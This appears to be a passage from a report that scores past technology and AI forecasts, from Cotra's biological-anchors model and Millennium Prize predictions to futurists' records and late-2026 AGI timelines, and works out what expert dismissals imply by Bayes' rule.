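None of these forecasters had to show how they reached their numbers. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, did so in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which is why we can find out where it went wrong. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms it was a forecast of grind. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with biology. One of these was the computation that a human brain performs, and another was all the computation in every animal brain over the course of evolution. She then estimated how quickly "effective" computation would grow, meaning the computation a developer can afford multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. The time left follows from a division:

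years needed = log(computation required ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Her median date was in the early 2050s, so it can't be scored yet, but some of her inputs can. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses John Crox's 2025 report card to compare them with measurements by the research group Epoch for the years since 2020.

Cotra was close on spending and the price of chips, so she more or less foresaw the rush to build giant data centres. Her larger error was on algorithms, which she assumed would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 200%. She also made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs. As a result, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 she had expected.

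The effect of each error is easy to work out roughly. Her 3.6 consists of about 1.3 for algorithms and 2.8 for computation, against measured factors of 3.0 and 3.6. The essay puts the distance to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. With constant growth from 2020, the formula gives:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth factor | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 | 22 |
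| Cotra's, with measured growth in computation | 4.7 | 18 |
| Cotra's, with measured algorithmic progress | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both measured | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for nearly all of the shift in the date. Cotra's own dates are later than the first row implies because she expected growth to slow down. The yearly rate matters this much because it compounds. By contrast, a tenfold error in the computation required shifts the date by less than two years at her growth rate and by one year at the measured rate. Critics mocked her stranger anchors, such as the one from evolution, but these hardly affected the result because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

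Cotra based her 30% on research into AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising images. Two researchers had found that the computation needed to match it halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because people can work directly on a narrow test, whereas nobody could optimise the training of a transformative model that didn't exist. Her argument sounds sensible, but other considerations outweighed it. Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slowest on easy tasks, as matching AlexNet was by 2020, because researchers have already found the obvious savings.

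Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other, and the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that it rested on a single paper. Her forecast was still too narrow, as her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered quantities such as algorithmic progress as single values. A range of 1.3 to 3.0 would have covered both the first and third rows of the table.

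The essay is a little generous in treating this record as encouraging for forecasting on the grounds that correcting one number would have made the model look prescient. With a dozen uncertain inputs, it's always possible to find one afterwards that corrects the answer, and the corrected answer, about 2030, is still unconfirmed. But the episode does show that a forecaster can be right about a mechanism that many critics disputed at the time and still miss the date by a long way.

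### Millennium Prize problems

The Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala use as an example of the unpredictable, is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute asked its new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve one of the others or substantially help solve it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy.

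In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a probability of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

Experts with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years, and that contest problems take an afternoon while these problems can take a career. Several thought that current language models could not produce deep new ideas and that researchers would need a new kind of system. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said of such problems in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious." Experts with high forecasts stressed that computers can check mathematics, which makes it easier to train AI on. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google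 DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the problems within about a year and a half.

In September 2026, twenty months after Hassabis spoke, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and confirmed it (The Innovation Insights, *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification*, 2026).

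The main arguments for low forecasts had failed. No new kind of system was needed, and the base rate of one problem in 25 years came from a period when only humans were trying to solve the problems. Hassabis's prediction, which sceptics had discounted as company boasting, was off by a couple of months, although a rival company achieved what he had predicted.

Experts who gave 20% by 2030 had not dismissed the idea. Spread evenly over the period, that is between 4% and 7% a year, depending on whether they allowed for the Clay Institute's rules. Two problems were then solved within fifteen months. The forecasters closest to the event have less excuse. By the spring of 2026 the panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Yet the institute's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium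 problem would be solved by the end of 2026, Williams reports. Prediction markets also gave low odds to the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires that the AI work alone and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. The median date was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. Another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020), stood at 38% in late 2025, well above the panel's median for 2030.

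LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. With the Poincaré conjecture it waited more than seven. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, found this rule and used it in his forecasts of 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. A proof from 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the forecasts for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". An expert who gave 10% because AI seemed far from such results will then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01, even though events contradicted the prediction in substance.

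A second condition could also cause trouble where AI has only assisted, since five specialists must agree that the AI's part probably "could not have been produced without the AI". Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

The panel was also slow to anticipate progress in forecasting itself. In a February 2026 LEAP report, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' accuracy on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI now equals or beats the best humans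 on traditional forecasting questions.

Parity is a lower bar than a win, and some forecasters had said in advance that an early win would not mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists their reasons. The human baseline came from a single exercise in 2024. Many questions were about weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgment. With new systems tested every two weeks, one might also succeed by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest, but the objections are fair. Even so, the panel expected the milestone later than it seems to be arriving.

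### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Recent AI forecasts have also predicted some advances too early, mostly in tasks done outside a computer. The researchers Grace surveyed expected machines to fold laundry by about 2021 and to staff a bank's phone lines by 2022. In 1960, Simon expected people to keep their advantage longest in handling rough physical surroundings and in dealing with people face to face, and on that point he was more accurate than the experts surveyed 56 years later.

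AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal was a hit. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The 20% success rate means little because the list is small and consists of the most prominent predictions its compilers could find. Some of the misses also seem to have been wrong mainly about timing, since companies now routinely give work to AI agents. The radiologist prediction is a clearer miss, because hospitals still employ radiologists five years after the deadline.

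A forecaster can be right about the pace of AI but wrong about its consequences. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, is an example. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade. The one clear miss was the prediction that models anyone can download would become less important.

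Driverless cars have disappointed forecasters for longest. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, a figure that covers only the operator Waymo. LEAP's median expert nevertheless expected 7.3% in 2027, which would mean growth of 27 times in about three years. Mayland simply doubled the share each year:

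0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

He expected AI's abilities to be well ahead of their use, because companies would have to build the cars and go through regulations "from city to city."

The 2027 forecasts are not yet due, but the experts' number requires the share to triple every year for three years, a 27-fold increase. Mayland considered that an accident might lead to a regulatory backlash that stops growth for a year. A year without growth would cut the experts' 2027 figure to about 2.4% and Mayland's to about 1.1%.

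## How often dismissed developments happened

People who argue that forecasters dismiss too much tend to cite the same few examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called harnessing its energy "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in 1942 he ran the first one at the University of Chicago.

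In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used all three to argue that people outside a leading project, and often those inside it, cannot tell when a breakthrough is close. The philosopher Toby Ord retold them in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. The 80,000 Hours page for a podcast interview with him, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, repeats two of them.

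### Flight, fission and the choice of examples

When eminent scientists confidently rule out a technology, Ord thinks we should become more sceptical of the technology, but not bet our lives on their being right. Yudkowsky grants that people also said flight was decades away when it was. But he argues that an expert who doesn't see how to do something feels much the same fifty years before the breakthrough as two years before. If so, the expert's estimate of "fifty years" tells us almost nothing about the date, but this doesn't mean that the expert is usually wrong.

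Suppose experts had announced every year from 1853 to 1902 that nobody would fly within ten years. The first forty announcements would have been right and the last ten wrong, a failure rate of 20% for a technology that did arrive. Including technologies that never arrive would lower the rate, because every dismissal of them is correct. Collections of quotations overstate the rate because people naturally pick dismissals that failed, such as one from 1901.

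*Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird's reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, re-examines the stories, largely by drawing on Ord's footnotes. The Wright story comes from a speech Wright gave in France in 1908. He may have invented the remark, remembered it as more striking than it was, or made it once in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. He didn't publish it at the time, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public.

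When asked what he meant by a "remote possibility," Fermi said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, objected that ten percent is not remote if it is the chance that you will die. Fermi may have been perfectly calibrated at that figure, but only his other forecasts could show whether he was. Rutherford's case is unclear for different reasons. His confidence irritated Szilard into looking for a method, historians disagree about how much Szilard worked out and when, and Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon.

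Aird also checked two quotations from a list Yudkowsky had linked to of people who had declared flight impossible. He could substantiate the first, but for the last he found only inspirational pages repeating it without a source.

Commenters on the post defended the stories. One argued that a dismissal that provokes its own refutation should make us trust experts less, since nobody could have foreseen it. Another pointed out that three years before Fermi built a chain reaction, he still thought one was probably impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information that mattered. The same commenter added that the word "remote" misleads listeners whatever the speaker privately believes. This last objection seems right for anyone who has to rely on public statements, and it makes Fermi's remark at least as much a failure of communication as of forecasting.

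None of this answers Aird's main complaint, which is about selection. People looking for expert mistakes found four, and he thinks we would expect that almost as much if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. He also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all used the same small set of cases. They may have influenced one another, or clear-cut cases may be hard to find. Still, hand-picked examples can give a minimum rate if the pool is small. If there have been about a hundred really important technologies, and both flight and nuclear weapons took nearly everybody by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did so.

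Lists of wrong dismissals and lists of failed predictions don't show how often either error occurs. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted wrong dismissals into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. A well-known example is a 1920 *New York Times* editorial claiming that rockets could not work in space because they would have nothing to push against. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) accepts Clarke's lesson that proving a technology won't happen is harder than it looks, but notes that the same arguments can be made in the other direction. It would be just as easy to compile a list of predictions that failed, such as flying cars and undersea cities.

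### A rule and a count

To estimate how often dismissed developments happened, we need lists of them made beforehand. The following count treats a development as dismissed if forecasters named it in advance, specified a period, and either gave it a probability of 10% or less or said it would not happen. It counts as realized only if it happened as worded within that period.

Three sources meet this rule, at least roughly. Two others list developments that their makers considered less likely than not, or outside the expected course, but did not dismiss. The table separates the two groups. The counts of dismissed and realized developments for Tetlock's study and the 2022 tournament are original to this report, as are all percentages and intervals and the verdicts on the Hudson Institute's items and on *Global Trends 2015*.

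| List | Years ahead | Number on the list | Realized | Share realized | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed** | | | | | |
| Hudson Institute, 10 radical possibilities (1967) | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Tetlock's questions, forecasts of zero (1988 and 1997) | 5 to 25 | About 53 | 0 to 3 | 0–5% | 0–15% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Up to 3 | At most 38 | At least 3 | At least 8% | 3% or more |
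| All dismissed | | About 101 | 3 to 6 | 3–6% | 1–12% |
| **Only thought less likely** | | | | | |
| Hudson Institute, 25 less likely items (1967) | 33 | 25 | 0, or 4 with partial cases | 0–16% | 0–35% |
| *Global Trends 2015*, 8 discontinuities (2000) | 15 | 8 | 0, or 3 with partial cases | 0–38% | 0–69% |
| All five lists | | About 134 | 3 to 13 | 2–10% | 1–16% |

The intervals show which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with so few cases. They use a standard method named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. When none of n developments happened, the upper end of Wilson's interval is

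3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

or 28% for a list of ten. Where the number realized is itself uncertain, the interval in the table runs from the lower end for the smaller number to the upper end for the larger. The Hudson Institute's 35 items together give 0%, with an interval up to 10%. If the four partly realized items count, they give 11%, with an interval from 5% to 26%.

Tetlock's row is an estimate, because Tetlock and colleagues counted forecasts rather than developments. Participants gave a zero, meaning closer to 0 than to 10%, in about 65% of their answers to 82 questions. If they had all agreed on which questions deserved a zero, they would have dismissed about 53 developments. At most 5% of the zeros were wrong, so at most 2 or 3 of those 53 would have happened. But forecasters disagreed, and one person's zero was sometimes another's 40%, so 53 is a stand-in for a number that can't be recovered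 from the published totals.

The tournament row gives only a minimum share. Of the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters put less than 10% on at least three results that then happened: the scores on two AI tests and the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. There is no published count of how many of the other 35 questions involved something they had rated that low. If they had dismissed only 15 things in all, the tournament's share would be 20%, but the combined share for all three lists would rise only to about 8%. The domain experts gave one of the three results less than 10%, so their minimum share is under 3%.

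RAND's charts would add two correct dismissals, the lunar military force and the fleet of weapons orbiting the sun. The 26 weapons that RAND's organisers rejected as infeasible or ineffective would have been better evidence than almost anything in the table, but they aren't on the charts.

Roughly one dismissed development in twenty happened on time. The forecasters were about right if dismissing a development meant giving it about a 5% chance. If they meant that it could safely be ignored, they were wrong about three to six times in a hundred, which is a lot for something like a war or a pandemic.

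### What the figure depends on

The number of dismissed developments that happened depends more on how the forecasts are worded and read than on the arithmetic. The number of realized items on the Hudson Institute's list ranges from zero to four, depending on whether laboratory-grown skin counts as a start on artificial organs, and the number among the Council's eight discontinuities ranges from zero to three. A dismissal is more likely to count as wrong if it is worded broadly or read loosely. The cut-off also affects the results. If it is 5% instead of 10%, the tournament has one realized dismissal, the Olympiad medal, and the share for the three lists falls to between 1% and 4%.

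The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the developments as independent. The tournament's three results all came from the same run of progress in language models. Five of the Hudson Institute's ten radical possibilities are harder versions of items on its longer list, so the two versions were almost bound to fail together. In Tetlock's study, about twelve separate events account for all the questions that resolved yes. If the cases came in clumps of three, the 101 dismissals would be equivalent to about 34 independent ones, and two failed dismissals in 34 are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 2% to 19%.

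The 2022 survey of AI researchers shows that forecasting errors can be strongly correlated. By the next year, eight of its 32 milestones had arrived, though the researchers had given each of the eight less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. A single product, ChatGPT, had reached five of the 32. On a list like this, the dismissals tend to be either nearly all right or badly wrong as a group, and an average over many fields hides this.

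The periods also differ. The Hudson Institute's items had 33 years to happen and the tournament's had three, yet a higher share of the tournament's items happened. This may only reflect how extreme the Hudson items were. But it means the 5% is not a rate per decade and can't be scaled up or down to fit other periods.

### The shifts that forecasters missed

Working backwards from what happened gives much larger numbers. The table below takes the 24 cases in which one of nine shifts fell within the period of a *Global Trends* edition, and adds eight shifts from the energy and population forecasts:

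- the break in the growth of American energy use after 1973
- the stall in nuclear construction
- the rise of wind and solar power
- shale gas
- the American baby boom
- the fall in American births after it
- the worldwide fall in birth rates
- the collapse of fertility in South Korea

An agency dismissed a shift if it published a figure or range that excluded it, and omitted the shift if it gave no figure. This test is looser than the 10% rule because the agencies gave no probabilities. The classification and the shares are again original to this report.

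| Forecasts | Shifts that happened | Forecast | Possible or partly forecast | Dismissed | Omitted | Dismissed or omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends*, four editions | 24 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 38% |
| Energy and population agencies | 8 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 88% |

The 88% figure is nearly useless as an estimate because most of the eight cases are well known precisely because forecasters missed them. Shifts that forecasters predicted are rarely written about. California's energy commission foresaw the slowdown in electricity demand, and adding that case lowers the share to 78%.

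The 38% figure is a better measure because it covers the same nine shifts for every edition, but hindsight affects it too, since people remember a change as a shift partly because it surprised them. Four of the seven correct forecasts concern China's rise, the least surprising item on the list. Adding two more changes that every edition had foreseen would cut the share from 38% to 28%, while replacing China's rise with a second financial crisis would make the Council's record look worse.

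These shares are consistent with the 5% rate. Across its four editions, the Council dismissed three shifts that later happened. At a 5% failure rate, that implies about 60 dismissals, or 15 per edition, which is plausible for reports with hundreds of confident sentences. Omissions have no similar total to divide by, and they account for six of the Council's nine misses, so a rate for dismissed developments leaves out its most common kind of miss.

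### Published figures

There seems to be no published estimate of how often dismissed developments happened. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found almost no assessments of long-term forecasts. It cites Fye and colleagues' finding that 38 to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% beyond that. Those were forecasts that something would happen, so the success rates don't measure how often dismissed developments happened.

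The nearest published number is the 15% in the review of *Superforecasting*, the share of events that happened although Tetlock's experts had given them little or no chance. This is three times the figure above, and the way he asked the questions explains a good part of the gap. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for instance that economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Someone who gave seven points to one outcome and three to another had to give the last one zero. (This is probably also why Tetlock, in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, speaks of 28,000 predictions and reviewers of 82,361, since each prediction would involve three ratings.)

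If the experts had assigned zero at random among three outcomes that each had a fair chance, they would have been wrong about a third of the time. They were wrong 15% of the time, so they knew something but used zero far too freely. The 15% measures overconfidence about everyday alternatives, such as growth of 3.5%, while the lists in the table mostly contain things that had never happened before.

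*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is harder to reconcile with a low base rate. It compares predictions Americans made in that period with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. General technical expertise improved accuracy only weakly at best, and expertise in the specific field did not improve it.

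If both kinds of prediction succeeded at about the overall rate, more than half of the predictions that things would stay the same failed, compared with one in twenty of the dismissals above. Two things probably explain much of the difference. People write down a prediction of no change mainly when somebody is already pushing for the change, so Wise's cases were presumably live controversies. The predictions also had a long time to fail, because Wise was writing 36 to 86 years after people made them. Unless a prediction of no change has an end date, the chance that it has failed grows every year. A steady 1% annual chance of change, for instance, compounds to about 22% over 25 years and 45% over 60.

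The 1985 American estimate on the Soviet Union was right about the next five years but wrong about "the foreseeable future." A dismissal without a date should count for much less than one with a date, even when both come from the same person.

Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on wide reading rather than a count, gives the same impression. It says that educated opinion at any given time has massively underestimated what would become technically possible, that self-described futurists have judged possibility better but expected things too soon, and that nobody has shown much ability to predict the social consequences. The *Global 2000* report fits this pattern, since it got food production nearly right and food prices badly wrong. So does EUISS's example of women's mass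 entry into paid work, a shift that no single invention caused.

### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

The lists in the table come from what panels and institutions judged unlikely. We can also check how often people who promoted strange ideas were right. Two attempts at this in 2022 reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Sceptics replied that people have always been bad at predicting such things. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation based on their stories rather than on accurate forecasts. Arb searched about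 a third of their non-fiction and also rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column is recalculated with every ambiguous case or near miss counted as wrong.

| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, Karnofsky | Share right, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
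| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Difficult predictions, all three | 25 | 37 | 12 | 40% | 34% |

Clarke, who had written about other people's failures of nerve, was wrong slightly more often than he was right. Asimov's record looks better when you read his predictions. In 1964 he expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their telephone screens, though he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover. Heinlein got only one of his 17 clearly scored difficult predictions right, and some of his successes were safe predictions that something would not happen, such as time travel.

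Karnofsky thinks a record of this sort is good enough. He argues that the three writers were making casual guesses, while people now forecasting AI put in far more work and state probabilities. After also looking at Kahn and Wiener, he distinguishes overconfidence from an inability to predict, which people often confuse. He concludes that past forecasters were overconfident, but many could still make interesting predictions with a 40 to 50% chance of coming true.

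In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their written predictions strictly as worded. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting ever-accelerating progress, got 4 of 59 right (7%), though his admirers credit him with 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon had the highest score, 10%. Many of the others had been too vague to grade. Luu found that the futurists relied on one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, and knew too little about the fields they discussed.

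Part of the gap between 7% and 47% comes from which forecasters were chosen. Luu accepts that the three novelists would still score significantly higher than his futurists under stricter marking. The rest comes from the marking itself, and Luu's criticisms of Arb's marking are mostly fair. He argues that Karnofsky should have counted near misses as misses instead of dropping them along with the ambiguous cases. Arb also marked as right some statements that were hardly predictions, such as a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Arb paid readers who found errors, and after one complaint it changed Heinlein's forecast of a single electronic brain controlling all aircraft from right to ambiguous, though the reader who complained would have marked it plainly wrong.

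Luu's most damaging point concerns the evidence on Kurzweil. Karnofsky had relied on two assessments by volunteers, mostly readers of the forum LessWrong. In the later one, on predictions for 2019, 52% of the votes were "false", and false or weakly false votes outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. These figures pool all the votes, although volunteers had skipped questions as they pleased. Luu instead averaged the votes for each prediction, and only 3 of 105 predictions came out as true. Karnofsky had already called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine", and these results make "fine" hard to defend.

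Luu suspects that Karnofsky rounded up at several steps because he wanted to vindicate long-range forecasts of AI, and the errors do all lean that way. Luu's strict figure of 7% suits a decision about whether to bet on Kurzweil's exact statements. To judge whether the developments he described were real possibilities, readers would also want to know how many came late. Kurzweil predicted driverless cars on the roads by about 2010 and then by 2019. They now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they are still false alarms under the rule used for the table.

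Luu also discusses the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports that he has won all 23 of his public bets that have come due, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims. No losses in 23 bets gives an upper limit of 14% on his rate of losing by the Wilson formula, but Caplan chooses which claims to bet against. He was also lucky at least once, when he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and Britain left on 31 January of that year. Luu found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the continued use of cochlear implants and the absence of a giant economic collapse. In 2001 Kurzweil also expected unlimited life expectancy within ten years, the sort of claim that sceptics correctly dismissed.

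## How the record should change a forecast of transformative AI

Most forecasts of transformative AI have not come due, so nobody can score them the way judges scored the Hudson Institute's list. But the old forecasts show which kinds of numbers tend to be wrong, and in which direction. To apply that to an AI timeline, a reader has to know which event it predicts, and the best-known timelines of late 2026 predict rather different events.

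### Where timelines stand in late 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, when more than half of the panel's members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

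The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds is nearer 2057.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave far earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that also includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, which is roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks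 will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

In the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival before late March 2028 and a 25% chance after October 2036. To qualify, a single system must pass a long conversation test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. An easier question about "weakly general" AI, which leaves out the car assembly, had a median of September 2027.

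| Forecasters | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Even odds by 2030 |
| LEAP experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
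| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Metaculus | One system passes a set of tests, including building a model car | Median November 2030 |

The first two rows are forecasts by the same people in the same weeks, yet they are twenty years apart. The gap between LEAP's experts and Metaculus on general AI is equally wide. Even the announcement of LEAP's results describes AGI both as beating the 90th percentile of human performance and, in a footnote, as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, which is harder.

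Experts give a different answer when asked about AI's effects. LEAP's panelists also placed AI on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, they gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10, which makes a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture. They gave only about a 20% chance that AGI will exist by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but some experts seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of AGI. Since transformative AI is defined by its effects, the question about the scale is more relevant to it than the question that produced the 2050 date.

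Forecasts can also appear to disagree because some people quote the most likely year and others quote the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in *AI 2027* in which AI surpasses humans in that year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

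But definitions can't explain the whole gap between these forecasts. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would have to be at least as capable as LEAP's AGI. Yet the AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance of such AI before 2028, while LEAP's experts give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP also requires a product on sale, a cost ceiling and a vote. Its forecast allows for a slowdown, and its panel answered half a year earlier. These differences might explain a few years of the gap. The rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research on itself.

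### What a dismissal is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of learning that experts have dismissed a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (share of true claims that experts dismiss ÷ share of false claims that experts dismiss)

The invented panel of 1975, for example, considered 200 developments, of which 13 happened. It had dismissed 9 of those 13 (69%) and 171 of the 187 that did not happen (91%), so the ratio is 0.69 ÷ 0.91, or 0.76. Before hearing the panel's view, a reader would give any development on the list odds of 13 to 187, a probability of 6.5%. If the panel dismissed the development, multiplying the odds by 0.76 gives 9 to 171, a probability of 5%.

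The panel dismissed most of the developments that later happened, and its dismissal was only very weak evidence against a development. Its "likely" ratings were much more informative. It gave them to 4 of the 13 developments that happened and 16 of the 187 that didn't. The first rate is 3.6 times the second, so a "likely" rating raises the probability of a development from 6.5% to 20%.

The next table applies the rule to a forecaster who gives transformative AI a 30% chance by some date and then learns that experts dismiss the idea. The numbers are hypothetical.

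| True claims that experts dismiss | False claims that experts dismiss | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 4% |
| 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 16% |
| 69% | 91% | 0.76 | 24% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 29% |
| 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 30% |

The number never rises above 30% in this table. It could do so only if experts dismissed true claims more often than false ones, in which case their dismissal would be evidence for a claim. The stories about Rutherford and the Wright brothers show that experts sometimes dismiss true claims, which is evidence about the first column but not the second.

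Few measurements of the likelihood ratio exist, but the Hudson Institute's lists allow a rough one. Kahn and Wiener left 35 of their 135 items off the table of very likely innovations. On a generous count, 49 of the 135 had happened by 2000, and 4 of those 49 (8%) were among the 35. Of the 86 that had not happened, 31 (36%) were among the 35. Dividing 8% by 36% gives a ratio of about 0.23, which would cut a probability of 30% to 9%. This is substantial evidence, but it comes from one pair of authors, and separate judges graded the table of very likely innovations by a different standard.

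This arithmetic is easy to misuse in two ways. The first is to weigh the experts' arguments and then lower the probability further because experts hold them. The ratio moves towards 1 as a forecaster learns what the experts know. The second is to count ten experts who repeat one argument as ten separate dismissals. Applying the ratio of 0.76 ten times would push a probability of 30% below 3%.

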